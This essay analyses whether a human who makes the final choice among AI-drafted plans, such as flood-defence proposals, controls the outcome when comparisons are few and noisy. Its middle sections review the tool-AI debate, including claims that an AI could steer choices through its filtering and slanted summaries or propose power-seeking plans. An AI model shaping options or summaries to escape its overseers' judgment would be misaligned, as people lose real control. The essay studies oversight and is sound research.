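# Whether limits on human comparisons leave the real selection to the AI that filters the options

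## The argument and where it comes from

An AI system can write far more proposals than a person has time to read. The common remedy is to let software narrow them down and leave the final choice to the person. Recruiters work this way with job applicants, and so do shoppers. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) is an economic model of consumers who hand product selection to an AI but keep the final purchase decision. One argument is that the AI does most of the selection in such cases before a person looks, because people can make only so many comparisons and get some of them wrong.

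Suppose a city asks an AI for plans to protect a riverside district from flooding, and the AI drafts 10,000 of them. They differ in where the walls go, how much they cost and which streets would still flood in a bad year. The official choosing one has time for 100 comparisons, each a judgment about which of two plans is better. Even that is generous, because 100 comparisons can involve 200 different plans, which would take 33 hours to read at ten minutes each. Reading all 10,000 would take nearly ten months of full-time work.

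The 10,000 plans make up the *proposal set*, and the 100 comparisons are the official's *comparison budget*. Because 100 comparisons are too few to cover the set, the AI ranks the plans and discards most of them before she sees any, a step called the *filter*. The remaining plans, say 20, form the *shortlist*, and she uses her comparisons on those. "Best" here means best by the standard she would apply after full reflection, which may not match what she picks when she is tired.

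### The argument in six steps

1. Human comparisons are noisy: the official sometimes picks the worse of two plans.
2. The comparison budget is far smaller than the proposal set.
3. The plans are near-equal, so she has to detect small differences.
4. So she cannot identify the best plan in the set.
5. So something other than her comparisons must narrow the set.
6. So most of the effective optimization lies in the AI's filter.

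Steps 1 to 3 are factual claims about people and plans, and they will hold in some settings and fail in others.

Step 4 is a mathematical claim. For a given error rate, budget and set of gaps between plans, either some procedure finds the best plan with decent probability or no procedure does. For the flood plans, the budget alone seems too small. Each comparison can eliminate at most one plan, so even 100 error-free comparisons can establish a winner among only 101 plans, leaving the other 9,899 unexamined. Noise and near-equality make the task harder still. The official could still succeed if the plans are structured so that judging one tells her something about thousands of others, because counting eliminations one at a time would then understate what she can do.

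Step 5 is a weaker claim than it seems. The "something" could be an AI ranking, but it could also be a rule the official writes herself (nothing above $40 million), a team of junior colleagues, or a lottery. A lottery would cut 10,000 plans to 20 just as an AI would, but without optimizing anything.

So step 6 doesn't follow from step 5 without further argument. Step 6 divides the credit for an outcome between two stages that both contributed to it. Saying that one stage did "most" of the selection requires a way to measure selection, and reasonable measures may give different results.

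The AI can do most of the selecting without steering the outcome. Suppose the official told it to rank plans by flood damage avoided per dollar, and it does exactly that. The filter then does nearly all of the selecting, but for an aim she set. It would steer the outcome only if it favoured different plans from the ones she would favour, and her choice among the last 20 couldn't undo the difference.

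### What rests on the final choice

The answer matters because people often cite the human's final choice as the reason a system that proposes options stays under human direction. A newspaper column by Frank Ng and Ryan Ng, *Understanding AI's potential*, gives the everyday version of this argument: "AI industrializes pattern exploration. It does not industrialize selection." On this view, having more options makes the human's part more valuable, since someone still has to decide which option fits the objective.

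*Atria Dawn* (2026), from a team at Fudan University, contains a more careful version of the argument. It examines how people and AI agents divided the work of building a new model, using 769 task records from 56 participants. Agents frequently proposed methods and carried out revisions, while humans kept most of the final decisions. The team interprets this as a shift of human effort toward judging what is worth pursuing, and it wants humans to keep accountable authority over the direction of development.

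That finding concerns who made the final choice. It would be the same whether the agents had put forward two methods out of two or two out of two thousand, so it can't settle how much of the selection humans did. But the Fudan team also describes researchers using their experience to rule out whole lines of work before anyone spends resources on them. A model in which the person only appears at the end leaves out this earlier human selection.

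In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) assessed an AI recruitment tool for a municipality before it was introduced into the hiring process. They argue that the question of why a candidate was rejected concerns the whole process, including the acceptance criteria and the competition, rather than an algorithm. Suppose such a tool ranked applicants and sent the recruiter only those above a threshold. The recruiter would still make every hire, but this would not protect applicants below the threshold, because the recruiter would never see their applications.

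### The tool AI dispute

The AI safety version of the question goes back to May 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He criticized the institute, which researched the dangers of advanced AI, and thought it had overlooked a safer design, which he called tool AI.

Karnofsky modeled his idea of a tool on Google Maps, which scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic and shows the best one. The user can take it, ignore it, or change the settings and get another. In his account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximize some parameter, given a fixed body of data. An agent then executes the action, while a tool only summarizes the calculation for a human, including which other actions would score well. He argued that an advanced AI running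 in tool mode could be extraordinarily useful and far safer, since nothing in its instructions would give it a reason to trick anyone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that this picture leaves out the search. Karnofsky had earlier sketched his idea in code that loops through every possible action and reports the one that scores highest. No planner can do that on a hard problem, and even Google Maps doesn't check every route. In Yudkowsky's example, anyone can count the moves in a proposed Rubik's Cube solution, but it took decades to show that 20 moves always suffice, and in 2012 nobody could compute the shortest solution for every position. A planner's answer therefore depends partly on its criterion and partly on which answers its algorithm can easily reach.

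Selection of the flood plans therefore begins before the filtering. The 10,000 drafts are a tiny sample of the plans someone could draw up, and the AI's way of drafting determined which plans were in that sample. Step 6 counts only the filtering, so if anything it understates the AI's share of the selection.

Yudkowsky also came close to asking the question behind step 6. He wrote that he had thought a lot about what a human's approval of an AI's suggestion adds, and how much, but hadn't made much progress on saying it precisely.

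Karnofsky's code reports a single action, so the person has nothing to compare and can only accept the plan or send it back. In the comments under *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Karnofsky described how he expected people to keep control. They would run the program, question it about the effects of the policy it prints out, adjust the criterion if the policy looks destructive, and run it again. Once the policy looks safe, they would carry it out by other means. This defence could still work even if steps 1 to 4 are all true, because it relies on changing what the AI searches for. It fails if people can't tell from the output that the criterion is wrong.

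Stuart Armstrong's response, *Tools versus agents*, raised the problem of the number of options. Armstrong wrote that a tool AI asked to prevent human suffering would be more likely to list plans to kill everyone with plagues, nuclear weapons or nanobots, followed by plans involving lobotomies, than to offer an easy choice between killing everyone and curing all diseases. The good plans might not appear on the list at all. He granted that the list would still be worth having, since people could use it to correct the AI and ask again.

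Armstrong worried more about the summaries. Real plans would consist of long series of obscure actions, so people would have to judge them by the AI's own descriptions. The official would then depend on the AI for the content of each comparison as well as for the shortlist. Unlike the random noise in step 1, which tends to cancel over many comparisons, a consistent slant in the summaries pushes every comparison the same way.

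### Too many plans to read

About a decade later, the idea came up again in a long written dialogue between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI. Ngo considered a system that outputs plans but doesn't carry them out. In Scott Alexander's summary, *Practically a Book Review*, people would ask for a good plan and implement it if they liked it. As Alexander explains the problem, any plan powerful enough to be worth asking for would probably be well beyond the understanding of the people approving it. If the AI hands over a schematic for nanomachines, somebody has to check that the machines do what they are supposed to, and allowing more comparisons doesn't help someone who can't read the schematic.

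The closest precursor to the six steps is Raymond Arnold's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a reaction to that dialogue. Arnold paraphrases a conversation he had with the alignment researcher John Wentworth about asking an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, for a plan to cure cancer. He imagines an optimistic researcher who proposes to inspect the plans and drop the unfriendly ones. Arnold objects that she may be unable to tell which plans are unfriendly, and that if she reads each one carefully, she will have to get through a lot of plans before she reaches one that is actually good.

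Wentworth agrees that "the hard part lives in the choosing of the plans." He says the space of possible plans is exponentially large, most plans don't work, and most of those that do involve gaining power in ways hostile to human values. People instead picture asking for 100 plans and finding about half of them reasonable, he says.

The official's chance of finding a good plan depends heavily on the proportion of plans that are good. If half are good, she will need to read two on average to find one. If one in 10,000 is good and she reads 100 at random, she has about a 1% chance of finding one, assuming that her verdicts on the plans she reads don't help direct the search toward better ones.

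Unlike the six steps, Arnold and Wentworth's version has no budget and no model of noise, and its plans vary widely in value, with a few good ones and most useless or terrible. If good plans are that rare, missing them is a disaster, but a good one might also be easy to recognize once the official sees it. If the plans are near-equal, as in step 3, the official will struggle to find the best one but may lose very little by settling for another. Anyone who combines the high stakes of the first case with the difficulty of telling plans apart in the second needs to show that both can hold at once.

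Researchers outside the safety debate have also studied systems in which an algorithm filters the options and a human chooses from what remains. Kate Donahue and colleagues, in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023), model an algorithm that selects a few items from which a human picks one, partly to cover cases where the full set is too large for the human to explore. Song, Shahkar and colleagues, in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025), extend this to algorithms whose preferences differ from the user's. In their example, Alice chooses among three routes and mixes up the best two one time in ten, so on her own she takes the best route 90% of the time. A map program that shows her only the best and third-best routes raises that to 100% by removing the one she confuses with the best, even though it ranks the routes differently than she does. Song and colleagues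 study when users end up better off, and leave open how much of the selection is the program's and how much is Alice's.

Other work supplies the practical case for step 5. Lane (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, observes that organizations often receive more ideas than they can manage and must screen many out before evaluating the best ones properly, a stage where language models could help. This kind of overload predates AI. *Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026) also uses language models to rank large pools of candidate answers, because a single reader has to go through closely similar candidates one after another, while models can compare whole pools in parallel. Two groups of models, ranking separately and without knowing where the candidates came from, agreed on the top one for 7 of 12 prompts. For the other 5, the top candidate depended on which group did the ranking.

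Each part of the argument has been made before, but no published source appears to combine the six steps and conclude that the filter does most of the selection.

The six-step argument applies only where no automatic test settles which option is best. This limit came up in the comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*. Ngo suggested replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, starting with beating a grandmaster at chess, where the worry about an oracle's plans clearly doesn't apply. As one explanation, another commenter suggested that chess moves and mathematical proofs are easy to verify. If the city had asked for a proof, a proof-checking program could go through all 10,000 attempts without using any of the official's 100 comparisons. For the flood plans, a simulation can show whether a wall holds back a given height of water, but not whether sparing the old market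 is worth another $3 million.

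## How much one human comparison tells, and what it costs

How much the official learns from her 100 comparisons depends on how often she picks the better plan. Researchers usually describe this with one of two models, which differ on how often she does so when two plans are close in value.

### Two models of error

In the simpler model, every comparison has the same accuracy, p, the probability that she picks the better of two plans. Guessing gives p = 0.5. If p is 0.75, she gets about 25 of her 100 comparisons wrong. The model is easy to calculate with, but it gives her the same chance of error whether two plans differ by one flooded cellar or a flooded hospital.

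In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person picks the better of two plans depends on the gap between their true values. That probability is 1 / (1 + e^−gap), where e is about 2.718. Suppose plans A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 1.9 on this scale. She prefers A to B 73% of the time, because the gap is 1, and A to C 75% of the time, because the gap is 1.1. She prefers B to C only 52.5% of the time, because the gap is 0.1.

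Much of the theory needs only weaker assumptions. In *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017) use the edge over guessing, p − 0.5. They assume that A's edge over C is at least as large as either A's edge over B or B's edge over C, and no larger than their sum. The three plans satisfy both conditions, since the edge is 0.231 for A over B, 0.025 for B over C and 0.250 for A over C.

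The evidence suggests that people compare two options more accurately when the gap between them is larger. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare work by AI models with work by human experts, and the graders agreed with each other most when the model was weak and its work was easy to tell apart from the experts'. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who judged which of two AI-written arguments was more persuasive were also more consistent when the gap was large. But accuracy depends on the difference a person can perceive, so a large difference that is hard to see will produce the same errors as a small one.

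### The most that one answer can convey

One bit of information halves a set of equally likely candidates, so picking one plan out of 10,000 takes log₂(10,000), or about 13.3 bits. An error-free answer to a yes-or-no question supplies at most one bit, and errors reduce that by an amount that depends on how often they occur.

The information that an answer gives about the plans equals the uncertainty in the answer beforehand, minus the uncertainty that would remain for someone who already knew which plan was better. The first quantity is at most 1 bit, because there are only two possible answers. The second comes entirely from the official's errors. To someone who knows the truth, her answer is like the toss of a coin that lands on the right side with probability p, and the uncertainty of such a coin is its entropy:

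H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

One comparison therefore conveys at most 1 − H(p) bits. At p = 0.75 the entropy is 0.81, which leaves 0.19 bits.

| Accuracy (p) | Bradley-Terry gap | Most bits per comparison | Most bits from 100 | Repeats to settle one pair with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.007 | 0.7 | about 270 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.029 | 2.9 | about 65 |
| 0.75 | 1.1 | 0.19 | 19 | 9 |
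| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.53 | 53 | 3 |

At p = 0.6, 100 comparisons together carry at most 2.9 bits, enough to narrow 10,000 plans to about 1,300. At 0.75 they could carry 19 bits, which is more than the 13.3 she needs, so the information limit alone doesn't rule out success. But she would reach that limit only with questions that bear on all the remaining plans at once, such as whether the best plan is in the first half of the pile. She learns nothing about the other 9,998 plans by comparing plan 17 with plan 4,052, unless they share features with those two.

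The last column assumes that she repeats the same comparison and goes with the majority. Near p = 0.5, halving the edge over guessing quadruples the number of repeats needed. Falahatgar and colleagues use the same relationship in a routine that repeats a comparison until one side is clearly ahead or it reaches a cap. For a guaranteed error rate of 5%, the cap is 30 repeats at p = 0.75 and 738 at p = 0.55. These caps are higher than the table's figures because they come from a cautious general bound. On either calculation, 100 comparisons are too few to reliably settle even one pair at p = 0.55.

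### When repeating a comparison doesn't help

Those figures also hold only if the errors in repeated comparisons are independent. If the official compares the same two plans again after lunch, she will probably remember what she chose and why, and her second answer will add little to the first. Asking colleagues works better, but it reduces only the errors they don't share.

Suppose plan A is better than plan B by 1 unit on the Bradley-Terry scale, but B comes with handsome drawings that add 1.5 units to every reader's impression of it. Each reader then picks A only 38% of the time. If 101 readers vote, the probability that the majority chooses B is above 99%, so adding voters makes the wrong answer more likely. The slanted summaries that Armstrong worried about would have the same effect, since every reader would rely on them.

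In general, averaging m judgments shrinks the independent part of the error by a factor of √m and leaves the shared part unchanged. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, use this split to simulate a research field in which many studies rely on AI. Extra studies reduce the independent error, but the bias they share "never averages away".

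Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took 45 pairs of competing ideas from published papers on language processing and asked expert researchers which idea in each pair had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Five researchers judged each pair, and their majority was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%). Five independent judges who were each right 60% of the time would reach a correct majority on about 68% of pairs.

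So either the researchers were individually close to guessing, or they tended to make the same mistakes. We can't tell which from how often they agreed. On average a researcher sided with the majority 75.1% of the time, but people tossing coins in groups of five would side with their own majority 69% of the time. Wen and colleagues found that people often favored mathematically complex ideas that didn't work, which is probably a shared bias. With only 45 pairs, the majority's true accuracy could be well above or below half.

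### Scores, screens of ten and quick scans

The official could give each plan a score instead. A four-point scale carries its maximum of 2 bits only if people use all four points equally often. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, reports how human reviewers used such a scale in 125,031 initial reviews for ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference. They gave 57.5% of papers a 2 and only 1.5% a 4. Scores distributed like that would carry about 1.5 bits even if reviewers never made mistakes.

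Scores also vary with how harsh the reviewer is. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, fitted a model to about 6,000 review scores from NeurIPS 2014, another machine learning conference. Reviewers' general harshness or generosity explained about 9% of the variation. A comparison removes this problem because the same person judges both options. The rest of the variation split almost evenly between quality that reviewers agreed on and opinions particular to each reviewer. Comparisons don't remove those differences of opinion.

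Picking a favourite from a screen of ten plans conveys at most log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, compared with at most one bit for choosing between two. But the person has to read all ten plans to make the pick, and finding the best of ten through error-free pairs would take nine comparisons. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), people took significantly longer over each step with lists than with pairs. The experts in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) could express more preferences in the same time on a screen showing groups, though they found it more demanding. Showing many options at once may therefore save time overall, but each pick takes more effort.

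Quick scanning saves more time when many options are obviously bad. At five seconds each, the official could glance at all 10,000 plans in 14 hours and throw out the ones that flood the hospital. Suppose a glance conveys a quarter of the difference she would notice on a full reading. A gap of 12 then works like a gap of 3, and she picks the better plan 95% of the time. A gap of 0.5 works like 0.125, and her accuracy drops from 62% to 53%, so scanning does very little to sort the good plans.

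Conference reviewing shows a similar pattern, even with careful reading. Cortes and Lawrence followed up the 2014 NeurIPS submissions seven years later. Review scores did not correlate significantly with later citations among accepted papers, but there was some correlation among rejected ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but the result fits their conclusion that the process was good at identifying poor papers but not good ones.

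### How often people agree

NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two independent committees. In 2014, the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the larger 2021 experiment, which duplicated 10% of submissions without telling the reviewers and compared decisions on 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23.0% of them, compared with the 35.1% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. The 23.0% figure counts as agreement 118 papers that were withdrawn after their authors saw the reviews, and excluding those papers raises the disagreement rate to 26.6%. Some of the disagreement was over borderline papers, and treating adjacent borderline verdicts as consistent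 lowers the 23.0% to 16.0%.

The committees agreed least about the top papers. One recommended 29 papers for oral or spotlight presentations and the other 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced about one. Beygelzimer and colleagues caution that these choices also depend on factors such as interest to a broad audience. Even so, the official faces the same kind of task when she chooses among plans that are all good.

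Review decisions don't seem to have become more consistent since. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used public scores to estimate how often a second committee would have reversed ICLR's decisions from 2017 to 2025. The estimates range from 20% to 25%, with no robust trend. They are probably a little low, because the same method gave 21.9% for the NeurIPS 2021 papers, where the observed rate was 26.6%.

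Individual reviewers agree much less than committees do. Across 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027, Guo found a rank correlation of 0.20 between one reviewer's score and the average of the other two, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *DeepInstructor* (2026) gives 0.18 for 112,001 pairs of reviewers. The committees' average initial scores at NeurIPS 2021 had a correlation of 0.575, so averaging several reviewers removes some of the noise.

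Bao and colleagues analyzed 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences in several fields. They found that when one reviewer preferred one paper to another, a second reviewer ordered them the same way 61.0% of the time.

The rate at which people agree puts an upper limit on their average accuracy. If two people apply the same standard, make independent errors and are each right with probability p, they are either both right or both wrong, and so agree, with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 61% then implies an accuracy of 73%. Average accuracy is lower than that if some comparisons are harder than others or if people share biases, since both raise agreement.

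How often people agree when comparing AI outputs varies widely with the task. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, people agreed on which argument was more persuasive 56.0% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues report 70.8% agreement among professionals, counting it as half an agreement when one person called a tie and the other had a preference. In *TaP* (2025), agreement on pairs of chatbot responses was nearly 80%.

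| What people compared | Agreement | Highest average accuracy | Bits at that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive arguments (*STATe-of-Thoughts*) | 56.0% | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Conference papers (Bao and colleagues) | 61.0% | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Professional work (Patwardhan and colleagues) | 70.8% | about 0.82 | 0.33 |
| Chatbot responses (*TaP*) | about 80% | about 0.89 | 0.49 |

The last two rows are rough because those studies allowed ties, which can be common. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people called 39 of 96 pairs of AI answers equally good. On the other 57, their preference matched an automated correctness score 72% of the time. If they had been forced to choose and had tossed a coin for the ties, that rate would have fallen to about 63%.

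*Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure for one-page research proposals. Individual reviewers ordered 83.1% of pairs the same way as the panel average, and picked the same top proposal for 70% of the research questions. But the average appears to include each reviewer's own ranking, which would inflate both numbers.

All these studies compare one person with others, whereas the official's accuracy is measured against her own considered standard. Two officials may disagree because one cares more about the old market, and each may be choosing correctly by her own standard. The limits in the table would then be too low for both. For substantial documents, an accuracy between 0.6 and 0.8 seems a reasonable guess, and lower when the options are close.

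### Hours and fatigue

Time per judgment varies even more than accuracy. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), people comparing short videos of a robot completed about 41 comparisons in 30 minutes, or one every 44 seconds. This is the nearest available measurement for slogans, which are probably faster to compare because reading a slogan takes less time than watching a video. Researchers in Wen and colleagues' study took an average of 9.1 minutes to compare two research ideas. For long documents, Patwardhan and colleagues measured 109 minutes for a professional's first review of a task. Their graders also had to write detailed justifications, so choosing without explaining might be quicker.

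| Type of option | Time per judgment | 10 judgments | 100 judgments | 1,000 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slogan | 44 seconds | 7 minutes | 1.2 hours | 12 hours |
| Research proposal | 9.1 minutes | 1.5 hours | 15 hours | 152 hours |
| Long plan | 109 minutes | 18 hours | 182 hours | 1,817 hours |

At this pace, the official would need four and a half working weeks to make 100 comparisons of long plans, and most of a year to make a thousand. At ten minutes a plan, 100 comparisons would take only 33 hours.

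People also tire well before they run out of time. The robot study needed 153 comparisons to cover every pair, but its designers stopped people at 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue, and participants were severely fatigued by then anyway. Fatigue is an old problem in interactive evolutionary computation, where a program generates designs, a person chooses the ones they like, and the program breeds new designs from those. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) cites Takagi's survey of the field, *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (2001), for a typical session length of only 10 to 20 rounds of breeding. If each round showed ten designs, the person would see 100 to 200 in total.

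Later researchers reduced the burden mostly by asking people for fewer judgments. In *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, Quiroz, Louis and colleagues had users pick a favourite from a small subset of a large population, and only once every several generations. This cut the number of evaluations tenfold compared with a standard system. The algorithm handled the designs and generations the user never judged.

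A limit of tens to hundreds of comparisons is therefore about right for research proposals. It is too strict for slogans, since someone could make 1,000 comparisons in short sessions over a couple of weeks. It is generous for long plans, since even 50 comparisons would take more than two working weeks. At the estimated 0.33 bits per comparison for professional work, each bit takes about five and a half hours of reading for long plans. Even with perfectly efficient questions, the official would need about 74 hours to single out one long plan among 10,000.

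## Whether a fixed budget can find the best of thousands

Suppose the official has no initial ranking, so any of the 10,000 flood plans could be the best. Three things then limit her chance of *identification* (ending up with the single best plan): how many plans her comparisons cover, how much information her answers carry, and how much evidence she needs to rule out every other plan. A budget can be large enough in one of these respects and far too small in another.

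### How many plans the budget covers

Since each comparison eliminates at most one plan, B comparisons can give her a winner among at most B + 1 plans. *Randomness in Competitions* (2012) gives the same count for single-elimination tournaments, in which N teams play N − 1 games. If she picks which plans to compare at random and never makes a mistake, her chance of finding the best of all n proposed plans is (B + 1)/n.

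| Comparisons | Plans covered | Chance of finding the best of 1,000 | Chance of finding the best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 100 | 101 | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 100% | 10.0% |

She could consider more plans by using her comparisons on 100 separate pairs. Those pairs would cover 200 plans, doubling the chance of including the best one to 2%. But she would then have 100 winners and no comparisons left to choose among them, and a random pick from those would be the best plan only 0.02% of the time.

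The figures in the table already assume perfect judgment, so better judgment can't raise them. The official can beat them only if he or she knows something before making the comparisons, or if the plans share features.

### How much information the answers carry

Naming one of 10,000 plans takes 13.3 bits, and naming one of 1,000 takes about 10. Dividing these figures by the most information one comparison can convey gives the smallest number of comparisons that could be enough. For 10,000 plans, that is about 460 comparisons at an accuracy of 0.6, 70 at 0.75 and 25 at 0.9. For 1,000 plans, it is about 340, 53 and 19 at the same accuracies.

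Ten comparisons are too few in all of these cases. A hundred are enough at 0.75 and 0.9 but not at 0.6, and a thousand are enough in every case. These figures assume that the official wants to be certain. If she accepts one failure in ten, the minimum for 10,000 plans falls to about 400 comparisons at 0.6 and 61 at 0.75, according to a standard result called Fano's inequality.

Meeting this minimum doesn't mean she can succeed. With 100 comparisons at 0.6 accuracy, Fano's inequality allows her up to a 28% chance of finding the best of 10,000 plans, but the coverage limit caps that chance at 1%. The information limit is looser because it assumes questions that split the possibilities evenly, and comparing two plans falls far short of that.

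*On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analyzes two tasks that show the difference. The first is to find where a new item belongs in a list already sorted from worst to best. Each comparison can rule out about half of the remaining positions, so 14 error-free comparisons are enough for a list of 10,000. The second is to find the largest item in an unsorted list, which takes 9,999 error-free comparisons for a list of the same length. The result of either task carries about 13.3 bits of information. When comparisons contain errors, the number needed still grows only with the logarithm of the list's length for the first task, but in proportion to the length for the second.

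The second task gets much harder if the official has to choose all the pairs in advance, perhaps to send them out as a survey. The number of comparisons she needs then grows with the square of the number of plans. Even if every comparison were correct, she would need all of the roughly 50 million possible pairs to be sure of finding the best of 10,000 plans.

### What it takes to rule out every rival

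*Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions* (2023), by the same team, derives an explicit minimum number of comparisons needed when each has a fixed accuracy. The proof compares two situations that are identical except that plan A is the best in one and plan 17 has moved up to first place in the other. The official's answers follow the same odds in both, except when she compares plan 17 with a plan it has overtaken. If she makes few such comparisons, she can't tell the two situations apart, and she will often name the wrong plan in at least one of them.

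Every other plan that might be the best creates the same problem, and each comparison helps to rule out only one of them. So the cost of ruling out one rival has to be paid n − 1 times:

comparisons ≥ (n − 1) × ln(1/(4δ)) / [(2p − 1) × ln(p/(1 − p))]

Here δ is the chance of failure she accepts, p is the accuracy of a comparison, and ln is the natural logarithm. The result is an average, since she may stop early when the answers are clear. The table sets δ at 0.1.

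| Accuracy (p) | Information minimum, 1,000 plans | Information minimum, 10,000 plans | Minimum for 90% success, 1,000 plans | Minimum for 90% success, 10,000 plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 343 | 457 | 11,300 | 113,000 |
| 0.75 | 53 | 70 | 1,670 | 16,700 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 25 | 900 | 9,000 |

The last two entries in the bottom row come from coverage, because the formula gives lower figures (about 520 and 5,200) at an accuracy of 0.9. Budgets of 10 or 100 comparisons are too small for every entry in the last two columns. A budget of 1,000 is also too small, except possibly for 1,000 plans at an accuracy of 0.9.

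This worst-case result applies to methods that must work whichever plan is best and however the others are ordered. But when accuracy is fixed, problems differ only in the order of the plans. The official can shuffle the plans before she starts, which makes every order equally hard, so the average case is as hard as the worst.

Zhu and colleagues also describe a method that comes close to the minimum when δ is very small. It runs a careful tournament among a small random sample, compares every remaining option with the winner, and then holds a second tournament among the options that beat it. The formula for the minimum is much less useful for small budgets. With 100 comparisons and 10,000 plans, it puts the chance of failure at no less than about 25%, but that chance is already 99% because so few of the plans can be compared.

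### Settling for a plan that is nearly the best

If several plans are almost as good as the best, the official might be happy with any of them. In *The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection from Pairwise Comparisons*, Ren, Liu and Shroff (2020) worked out how many comparisons it takes to find one. They count a plan as close enough if it would win at least 1/2 − ε of its comparisons with the best plan, where ε is the tolerance. With ε at 0.1, she would accept a plan that loses to the best up to 60% of the time.

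They proved that in the hardest cases any method needs, on average, a number of comparisons of order

(n/ε²) × log(1/δ)

The formula includes n because each plan needs its own evidence, and 1/ε² because close pairs need many repeats. The logarithm accounts for the extra comparisons needed for greater certainty.

"Of order" means that the expression leaves out a constant multiplier, so it shows how fast the number of comparisons grows but not the number itself. The proof also covers only tolerances below 1/128. At a tolerance of 1/128, n/ε² is about 16 million for 1,000 plans and 164 million for 10,000. The missing constant would have to be below about 1/16,000 for 1,000 comparisons to be enough even for the smaller set.

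Falahatgar and colleagues showed that a knockout with repeated matches achieves this rate of growth, so no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. Later rounds have fewer pairs, so the method repeats each match more often in them. Constants matter a lot here too. With ε and δ both at 0.1 and 10,000 plans, the method's caps on repeats add up to more than 10,000 comparisons per plan, although it can stop before reaching them.

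Ren and colleagues' lower bound on the comparisons needed to find the exact best plan is a sum in which each rival contributes 1 divided by the square of the best plan's edge over it, meaning its win rate minus one half. Suppose 9,900 flood plans would lose to the best one 95% of the time and the other 99 would lose only 55% of the time. Each weak plan adds about 5 to the sum and each close rival adds 400, so the close rivals account for 45% of the total even though they are only 1% of the plans.

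### Deadlines and numerical scores

The results for comparisons so far apply when the official can continue until she is sure enough, which researchers call the fixed-confidence setting. But she is in the fixed-budget setting, where she has B judgments and must then choose. Most fixed-budget theory concerns numerical scores instead of comparisons. Each sample is a noisy rating of one option, such as a reader's score of 0.7 out of 1 for a plan.

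The best-known lower bound comes from Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*. They write K for the number of options, T for the number of samples and H for the difficulty of the problem. To get H, take each option's shortfall from the best in average score, square it, divide 1 by the result, and add up the answers for every option except the best. If 9,999 rivals are each 0.1 behind, each contributes 100 and H is about a million. For any method, there is at least one problem on which the chance of missing the best option is at least

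(1/6) × exp(−400T / (H × ln K))

If every rival is 0.1 behind the best option, this formula gives minimum failure rates between 9% and 17% for sets of 1,000 or 10,000 options and budgets of 10, 100 or 1,000. That limit is weak, and strictly the theorem doesn't apply at these budgets, because its conditions require tens of quadrillions of samples for 10,000 options.

The more important part of the theorem is its ln K term, which is 9.2 for 10,000 options. On some problems, someone who doesn't know the difficulty in advance will need a budget larger by a factor of that order than someone who does. Wang, Tzeng and Proutiere (2023) point out in *Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* that an existing method called Successive Rejects, which splits the budget into phases and drops an option after each one, is as good as possible in the worst case, up to the constant of 400. But its original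 guarantee is meaningless unless there are more samples than options.

Two papers from 2026 examine how much harder a fixed budget makes the search. In *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification*, Balagopalan, Li and colleagues (2026) show how to turn a method that stops when it is sure into one that works within a budget. They divide the budget into equal stages and run the method afresh in each, with an extremely strict standard of certainty at first and looser ones later. The first run to finish within its stage supplies the answer. This requires more samples than the original method only by logarithmic factors.

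Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, proved that with three or more options, no method can match a "static oracle" on every problem. This oracle is a strategy that knows the true averages in advance and uses them to decide what share of the samples each option gets. Other methods fall short because a division of samples that suits one problem leaves too few for the crucial option in another. For 10,000 options, every method faces some problem on which its error rate shrinks at most 46% as fast as the oracle's, so it would eventually need more than twice as many samples to be equally reliable.

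So a deadline might multiply the number of comparisons needed by two, or by nine. Either increase is small compared with the effect of having 10,000 plans to rule out.

### A knockout with 127 comparisons

To see what roughly 100 comparisons can do, suppose the official draws 128 plans at random and compares them in pairs. She keeps the 64 winners, pairs those up, and repeats the process. After seven rounds and 127 comparisons, one plan is left.

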